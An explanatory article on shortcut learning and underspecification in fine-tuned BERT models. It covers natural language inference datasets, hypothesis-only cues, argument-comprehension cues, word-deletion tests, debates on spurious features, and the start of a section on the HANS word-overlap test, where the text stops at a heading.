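# Shortcut learning in BERT language models and its link to underspecification

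## How BERT is fine-tuned and tested, and what underspecification means

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a trained model scores well on a benchmark using a rule that stops working outside it. In the standard example, an image classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the cow is on a beach. The grass is a *cue*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data, and "grass means cow" is a *shortcut*. BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, became a much-studied case, partly because anyone with a single graphics card could retrain it in a few hours and compare the results. Those comparisons also led to discussion of *underspecification*. A training procedure may be able to return many different models with the same benchmark score, some relying on shortcuts and some not, so the score can't be used to choose between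 them.

### BERT and its two stages of training

As Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), the network learns first from unlabelled text and then from labelled examples. The first stage, pretraining, uses English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random, and the network has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the network receives a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and the original word 10% of the time. Blanks never occur in later tasks, so training only on blanks would create a mismatch between pretraining and those tasks. Because any word might be a substitute, the network also has to keep a usable representation of every token.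 During pretraining, the network also learns to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source, as it does in half the pairs.

The resulting network turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. In the smaller version, BERT-base, the list has 768 entries and the network has 110 million adjustable weights. BERT-large has 340 million weights.

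Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a labelled task. Every input begins with a special marker, and the 768 numbers that the network computes for that marker serve as a summary of the whole input. A very small classifier multiplies this summary by one row of weights per label and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. With three labels, the classifier adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. All the other weights start from their pretrained values, and training adjusts old and new weights together. The standard recipe makes three passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 37,000 small updates for a dataset of 393,000 examples. This takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, whereas pretraining BERT-base took four days on sixteen chips. Researchers can therefore run a hundred fine-tunings in their experiments on BERT, but very few pretrainings.

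The result of fine-tuning depends partly on the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT repeatedly from the same pretrained network, varying the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Order matters because each update starts from the weights left by the last one, so two orderings can produce different final weights. Fine-tuning usually also includes dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each step. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares three seeds, identifies batch order and initial weights as sources of randomness in much larger language models too, and notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because each run is so expensive.

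The seed affects performance on an ordinary test less than it appears to from the raw scores, at least for BERT-base, the smaller model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of each BERT size on a small paraphrase dataset. BERT-base's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of that came from which sentences happened to be in the test set. The estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.21 points. The top 15% of seeds on the validation data beat the average by 0.09 points on the test data, so choosing seeds by validation score barely helped. For BERT-large, the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 2.08 points. Devlin and colleagues had already found BERT-large unstable on small datasets and kept the best of several restarts.

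### Natural language inference

Most of the BERT experiments on shortcuts use one task, *natural language inference*. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label is then "neutral"). The usual training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten genres of American English, from telephone calls to travel guides, and asked crowdworkers to write three sentences for each: one definitely correct given the premise, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The training portion has 392,702 pairs. One short example per label:

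| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | neutral |

BERT-base correctly labels 84.6% of the test pairs from the genres it trained on. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone had reached 72.3%, and always choosing the most common label scores 36.5%.

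### Why the benchmark score cannot identify the rule

That 84.6% comes from an *in-distribution test*, where the test pairs are new to the model but come from the same process as the training pairs. Such a test shows when a model has merely memorised its training data, but is much less useful for showing which general rule a model has learned.

The three pairs in the table already show why. Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and otherwise answers "not entailment". It gets all three right. "She", "turned", "to" and "him" are all in the first premise, while "never" and "house" are missing from the other two. A model that understands the sentences also gets all three right. More examples of the same sort will separate the two rules only if some of them have a hypothesis made of the premise's words and a label other than entailment.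 If such pairs are rare in the training data, they will be equally rare in the test data, and the two rules will end up with nearly the same score. (HANS, a stress test of 30,000 sentence pairs, supplies the missing kind in bulk.)

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. All three pass an in-distribution test, because the test pictures follow the same pattern. A plain three-layer network trained on these pictures used location. When the stars and moons appeared in other corners, its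 accuracy fell to chance.

They arrange decision rules in four nested classes. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star if there is any white pixel". The second contains the rules that fit the training examples, some of which fit only those examples. The third contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, which include both shortcuts and the intended rule. The fourth contains only the intended rule, which keeps working when location or size changes. A benchmark can show that a model has reached the third class, but not whether it has reached the fourth. Changing the test set separates the shortcuts from the intended rule, because a rule that counts pixels fails when object sizes are random, and a rule that relies on location fails when positions are random.

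The network learned to use location partly because of its architecture, not by chance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, could not have taken this shortcut. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another that fits equally well, and architecture is one source of it. Whether the data leave several rules open is therefore a separate question from whether repeated training actually produces more than one of them.

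### Underspecification defined

The formal vocabulary comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their unit of analysis is the whole pipeline, which D'Amour and colleagues define as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. The model's design fixes a *function class* $F$, the set of all the input–output rules it could implement. For BERT these are the rules that some setting of its weights would produce. Training examples come from a distribution $P$, and the quality of a rule $f$ on that distribution is its *risk*, the average loss:

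$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. Training looks for a rule with low risk, and the in-distribution test estimates the risk of the rule it finds. The *near-optimal set* $F^*$ contains the rules in $F$ that the pipeline could return with about the same, near-best risk. The pipeline is underspecified when this set holds many distinct rules. This is harmless if the rules all behave alike wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when they label inputs from outside $P$ differently.

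A simple example of underspecification is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the feature that ought to matter and $x_2$ is a cue. In the training data, both features always equal the correct answer. Every example then imposes the same condition, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which has infinitely many solutions. The weights (1, 0) use only the real feature, (0, 1) use only the cue, and (½, ½) use both equally. All three have zero error on the training data and on any in-distribution test. But when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, they output 1, 0 and ½, respectively.

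The random starting weights alone determine which solution training reaches, and so how far the finished model relies on the cue. Because the two features are identical in the data, each step of gradient descent (the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce the error) changes both weights by the same amount. The difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps its starting value, and training ends at $w_1 = (1+d)/2$. If the starting weights are all tiny, $d$ is close to zero and the training procedure brings every run near the even split, although the data are just as ambiguous as before.

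### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew of this effect well before BERT. Breiman (2001) named it the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, presents underspecification as the same effect in production-scale systems, and reports noticing only after the large study was finished that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

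The set of near-equal models is therefore called a *Rashomon set*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses a narrower term, *predictive multiplicity*, for cases where near-equal models give conflicting predictions on the data at hand. Two of Breiman's regressions would not count if they gave the variables different roles but made the same prediction for everyone. Predictions often do conflict. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people.

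Marx and colleagues also prove a bound on how often two models with similar accuracy can disagree, which is useful for BERT. If the best model has error rate $R$ and its rival is at most $\epsilon$ worse, the two can disagree on at most $2R + \epsilon$ of the examples, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Two BERT models that each err on 16% of MNLI can therefore differ on at most 32% of it. An illustration in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which studies fine-tuned language models on standard benchmarks, reaches the bound exactly, with two runs that each score 60% and agree on only 20% of the items. The bound doesn't apply outside the benchmark, so two models with excellent MNLI scores may disagree on every sentence of a kind that MNLI hardly contains.

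Most research on multiplicity does not study the disagreement at issue in shortcut learning, where models match on the usual test but differ in accuracy on other kinds of input. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that only about 24% dealt with anything beyond conflicting predictions or explanations. They propose a wider definition in which two models show multiplicity if they match on the chosen performance measures but differ on another measure that matters. That measure can be accuracy on a different kind of input, and they list McCoy and colleagues' repeated fine-tunings of BERT as an example. Methods for removing multiplicity do not necessarily work for this kind of disagreement. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reconcile conflicting models partly by using a validation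 set to find and correct local biases. This can hardly help if the validation set has no examples of the inputs on which the models differ.

### Stress tests, and how underspecification shows itself

Researchers use *stress tests* to find out which rule a model follows. These tests evaluate the model on a selected subset of inputs or on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three designs. A *stratified* test splits an ordinary test set by some attribute and compares the parts, such as MNLI accuracy on magazine articles and on government documents. Williams and colleagues got 67.9% and 74.8%, respectively, from one pre-BERT model. A *shifted* test measures average performance on a new distribution, such as one created by appending "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. A *contrastive* test alters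 one thing in an individual input and measures how the output changes. For example, it can check whether a sentence-similarity model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

Testing a model on a different distribution exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops predicting the label there. MNLI has a second test set drawn from five genres absent from training, and BERT-base's accuracy falls only from 84.6% to 83.4% on it. This small drop doesn't show that BERT avoids shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both test sets under much the same instructions. Any cue that comes from their writing habits probably remains in the new genres.

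A low score on a stress test does not by itself establish underspecification. To test for it, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the seed. They check that the runs have practically equal in-distribution scores, then give all of them the stress test. If the stress-test results vary widely, the benchmark did not determine the behaviour in question, and the pipeline is underspecified in that respect. If the scores all drop by the same amount, the cause is something the runs share. It may be a *structural failure*, in which the cue is predictive in the training data, so even the best-scoring model must use it. It may also be a common inductive bias, as with the tiny starting weights in the linear example. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread between runs was substantially larger on stress tests than on the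 ordinary test set, sometimes by a factor of ten.

Wider scatter than the size of the stress test would produce by chance is strong evidence of underspecification. Narrow scatter is only weak evidence against it, because a few seeds sample a small part of the near-optimal set, and which part depends on what the experimenter randomises. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared sources of randomness on two datasets. Runs that varied through data shuffling or dropout were more accurate on average and agreed with each other more. Across the experiments, predictive disagreement peaked at about 50% of test cases. An experimenter who only reshuffled the data could therefore easily find closer agreement than exists across the full range of equally good models.

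## Answering from part of the input: single words and hypothesis-only cues

Natural language inference concerns the relation between two sentences, so a model should not be able to label a pair reliably from the hypothesis alone. In 2018, two groups of researchers trained classifiers on only the hypotheses. Both groups' classifiers scored far above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

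### Classifiers that never receive the premise

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent neural network. Both groups tested their classifiers on MNLI and on SNLI, an older dataset of 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions.

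| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, training genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The scores barely fall on MNLI's new genres, so the cues carry over to them. Gururangan and colleagues call such cues *annotation artifacts*. To find them, they calculated how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would if words and labels were independent. The results suggest that crowdworkers developed quick ways of writing hypotheses.

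| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | adding a plausible detail or reason |
| contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | negating the premise, or describing something incompatible with it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions to workers may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick"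 became a cue for neutral. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

Poliak and colleagues measured the same effect by calculating what share of a word's occurrences had a given label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "nobody" appeared 52 times, all in contradictions. But even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare, so a score of 67% must come from many cues together.

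A high hypothesis-only score does not always mean that a dataset is flawed. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten inference datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of the six, their classifier scored 86.6%, more than the best published model that used both sentences. That dataset's hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label correctly without a premise. Here the classifier seems to have learned something about the world rather than a habit of crowdworkers, such as often writing about sleep.

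Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models, which receive both sentences, depend on these cues. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three pre-BERT models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a contradiction without negation may require a subtler comparison of the two sentences.

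### BERT on argument comprehension

The best-known case involving BERT comes from a different task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. A model receives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate *warrants*, the unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim, and has to pick the right warrant. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

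Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT-large on the task's 1,210 training items with 20 random seeds. The best run reached 77%, against 79.8% for people without training in the task. The median run reached 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn at all. BERT's performance was suspiciously good because the items seem to require knowledge that the task does not supply, such as what a redirect has to do with a monopoly. Niven and Kao examined the items that were easy for BERT and found that it was exploiting words in the warrants, above all "not".

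They define three measures for a cue $k$ in a dataset of $n$ items. *Applicability*, $\alpha_k$, is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other. *Productivity*, $\pi_k$, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct. *Coverage* is $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$, the share of all items to which the cue applies. Suppose that there are ten items, that "not" occurs in exactly one warrant in six of them, and that this warrant is correct in four of the six. Then applicability is 6, productivity is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and coverage is 0.6. A model that picks the warrant with "not" whenever it can, and otherwise guesses, has an expected accuracy of

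$$\xi_k\pi_k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi_k) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 60\%.$$

Across the real dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, which gives about 57% by the same formula. On the test set alone, productivity is 0.52 and the formula gives just under 52%, so "not" by itself explains almost none of BERT's test score. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and two-word sequences such as "will not". BERT relied on the strongest cue word less than simpler models did, and apparently outperformed them by combining many weak cues.

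To measure how much such cues could contribute, Niven and Kao trained BERT on incomplete items. With only the two warrants, and so no argument to complete, the best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. This arithmetic is weak because the gains come from separately trained models and from the best of many runs, so they need not add up. The medians were also lower, at 67.5% with warrants alone, 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added. The experiment does establish that a model can come within six points of BERT's 77% without an argument.

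Their second experiment is much stronger. Every wrong warrant in the dataset supports the opposite of the claim. For example, if all other search engines redirect to Google, being able to choose not to use Google doesn't show that it is harmless. Niven and Kao could therefore mirror each item by negating the claim and swapping which warrant is correct. In the combined set, each pair of warrants occurs twice with opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly one of the two right. They trained BERT on the original items, then tested it on the mirrored set. The best run scored 53%, and the average was 50%.

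The standard deviation between runs was only about one point on this test, compared with four on the original (leaving out the runs that failed to learn). By the criteria of D'Amour and colleagues, such a uniform drop is not a sign of underspecification. However, the test would hide some kinds of variation, because two runs that rely on completely different words in the warrants would both score 50%.

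Removing one kind of cue doesn't remove them all. Models trained on mirrored items scored above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to patterns that span the claim and the warrant. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had reported that its own, weaker models learned nothing from such training. In *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021), Branco, Branco and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, on the cleaned dataset. RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5%, but models given only part of each item scored nearly as high.

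### Deleting nouns, verbs and other word classes

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) made the input incomplete by deleting every word of one grammatical class from MNLI, then fine-tuned BERT-base on the results. With intact data, accuracy was 83.7%.

| Deleted class | Deleted from training data only | Deleted from test data only | Deleted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
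| nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| determiners (the, a, every) | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

A model that never saw a noun during fine-tuning was only three points worse on normal sentences. Some of this resilience may come from pretraining, which taught BERT to fill gaps in text. The scores on damaged test pairs are harder to explain that way, because many of those pairs are close to gibberish. For example, BERT correctly labelled "The, or Where the?" as entailing "The of saving". Deleting adverbs lowered scores nearly as much as deleting nouns, although the test set contains more than four times as many nouns. This may be partly because English taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs.

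Talman and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that MNLI contains many artifacts. For comparison, they tested ANLI, a dataset whose crowdworkers had to write hypotheses that fooled a trained model. Deleting nouns from the test pairs in ANLI's first round of data cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) extended the deletions to other tasks and found that accuracy on paraphrase detection and sentiment classification stayed very high when the test data had no nouns. Researchers have since tried word deletion on much larger models.

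But BERT can label a damaged pair correctly without relying on an artifact. One contradiction it got right had the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". Neither is a proper sentence, but "not all" still conflicts with "every single". Word deletion shows that the remaining words predict the label, sometimes for legitimate reasons.

### Whether models with the full input use the cues

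None of these experiments shows whether a model that receives both the premise and the hypothesis uses the cue. A hypothesis-only classifier is a different model, and its success proves only that the cue is sufficient for a good score.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on full MNLI pairs, then tested it with the premise removed. Accuracy fell to 35.5%, close to the majority baseline. This result doesn't establish that BERT ignores hypothesis-only cues in normal pairs, because the model was never trained on pairs without a premise and the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

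In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) kept the normal input format. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put her in a green field, so the label was contradiction. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

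RoBERTa-base mostly changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, with 50 pairs for each. It was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, possibly because neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details, which are themselves a cue for "neutral". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is only a warning that models might be ignoring the premise.

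A larger test gave a less reassuring result for MNLI. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. Two random sentences are almost always unrelated, so the right answer becomes "neutral". They checked 50 of the swapped MNLI pairs by hand, and the label should have changed in all of them. They left out SNLI because its labels often should not have changed. BERT-base changed its answer on 74.6% of the swapped pairs and BERT-large on 64.3%, so BERT-large kept its original answer about a third of the time even though the evidence for it was gone. In five of the six model families tested, the larger version changed its answer less often.

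The presence of a cue was a poor predictor of whether models used it. On MNLI, hypothesis-only models scored up to 61.7%, and full-input models were often inattentive. Partial-input models also did very well on three reading-comprehension datasets, but full-input models changed their answers on more than 95% of swapped items. On RTE, a small inference dataset with weak hypothesis cues, attentiveness was close to 100%.

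Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with swapped premises, labelled "neutral", to the MNLI training data of T5-large, another pretrained language model. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. So versions of T5-large that differ in attentiveness to the premise can score equally well on MNLI. The two versions were trained on different data, though, so this doesn't show that repeated training on ordinary MNLI would produce both.

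The inference is also unsafe in the other direction: a dataset on which hypothesis-only models fail may still contain easy cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with an artificial dataset. They add one of three code words (A, C or E) to each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) to each hypothesis, so that the combination gives away the label:

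| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so it does not predict the label by itself, but a model that receives both sentences can look up the answer from the code words and ignore everything else. Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun solved 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. Given only "camera" and "The young boy is crying", the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". The training data contain many examples of children smiling at cameras. The swapped-premise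 test can miss a similar shortcut. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment would pass the test easily.

### Which word cues are spurious

Everyone in this debate agrees that "cat" should not be evidence of a contradiction. They disagree about words such as "not" or "amazing", which have something to do with the right answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the most radical position, which is that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their argument has four steps:

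1. Understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which says little about the meaning of the whole.
2. Any word can appear in a context that changes its effect. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, and a competent speaker knows this.
3. A model that relies on the word alone has therefore learned how often reviewers use it in certain ways, which is a fact about reviewers and not about how language works.
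4. To test competence, a dataset should make each word uninformative by itself. With two labels, the probability of either label given any one word should be 0.5.

They call a task that meets the last condition a *competency problem*. They accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants to sort reviews, but they object to treating success at sorting as evidence of understanding.

Real datasets can hardly meet the condition. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but rejects a fraction $r$ of those in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. Among the examples that remain, the probability of the favoured label given the word is

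$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is two thirds. Collecting more data doesn't bring $p$ back to 0.5. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, for a statistical test as well as for a model. Their test compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the unbiased share $p_0$ over $n$ occurrences of the word:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In a dataset with three equally common labels, a word that occurs 20 times, 60% of them with one label, has $z \approx 2.5$. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them with one label, has $z \approx 5.7$, although its imbalance is far smaller. Gardner and colleagues use a strict threshold because they test 28,000 words in SNLI, and only the second word would pass it. The method therefore picks out very common words, such as "for" and "to" as cues for neutral. Such cues seem to affect models too. When a fine-tuned relative of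 BERT was given a single word as its whole input, its predicted probability of entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this groups together two very different things. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset love pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and positive reviews will break as soon as the reviewers have different tastes, while the link with "amazing" is much less likely to break. Eisenstein's criterion is *counterfactual invariance*, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021)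 had formalised in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* as the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction.

Neither criterion implies the other. "Pizza" predicts the label, although changing the word doesn't affect the label. Conversely, if "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word predicts the sentiment, but changing any of them reverses it. Such perfect balance is extremely rare, so almost every word in a real dataset will correlate with some label, and statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations. Eisenstein argues that identifying them takes knowledge of the task. Even with that knowledge, *not* is hard to classify, because adding it to a hypothesis often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022)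 separates features that are irrelevant to the label from those that matter but don't determine it on their own, and argues that the second type is more common in language tasks.

Even if the competency argument is right, it leaves a practical problem, which Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) illustrate in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* with four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset is perfectly balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still label every phrase correctly by memorising all four, and will then probably label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". This is a small example of underspecification. Balancing pairs of words as well would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove the information a model needs to learn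 what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People constantly rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. If the text settles the answer, a model can score perfectly with or without the default, so whether it uses the default is underspecified by the benchmark. If the text doesn't settle the answer, following the default raises the expected score, and the errors it causes when it is wrong are structural failures.

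One of their proposals is to let models decline to answer in such cases. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a delighted viewer or a disappointed one. The classifier had to choose between positive and negative, and chose positive with 99.99% confidence.

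## Word overlap taken for entailment: the HANS test

A model that uses both the premise and the hypothesis can still take a shortcut by checking only whether their words match. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines *word overlap* as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Reusing the premise's words is the quickest way to write a hypothesis that it entails, so crowdworkers' entailed hypotheses tend to have high overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models mistake this overlap for entailment.

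### Three heuristics

HANS tests for three rules of thumb, each of which works for many ordinary sentences.

| Heuristic | Assumes that a premise entails | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
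| Constituent | any complete unit in its parse tree, which groups words into phrases and clauses | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic because every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and the subsequence heuristic is a special case of lexical overlap because every unbroken run consists of the premise's words. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, "the lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator danced.

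### Why MNLI makes them attractive

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies. The lexical overlap counts include all the subsequence pairs, which include all the constituent pairs.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

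About half of the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against treating overlap as entailment. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second crude rule, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and still treat overlap as entailment everywhere else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training examples, from which the model could learn that word order and sentence structure matter. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

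Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report a different number of exceptions in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, presumably because they matched words differently. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, which is still only 0.2% of the training set.

So relying on the shortcut barely lowers a model's benchmark score. A model that got all 261 of McCoy and colleagues' exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on the training set, and probably about as little on an in-distribution test. A model that used syntax correctly would label both the supporting pairs and the exceptions correctly and score slightly higher, so failure on HANS is not a structural failure.

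### How HANS is built

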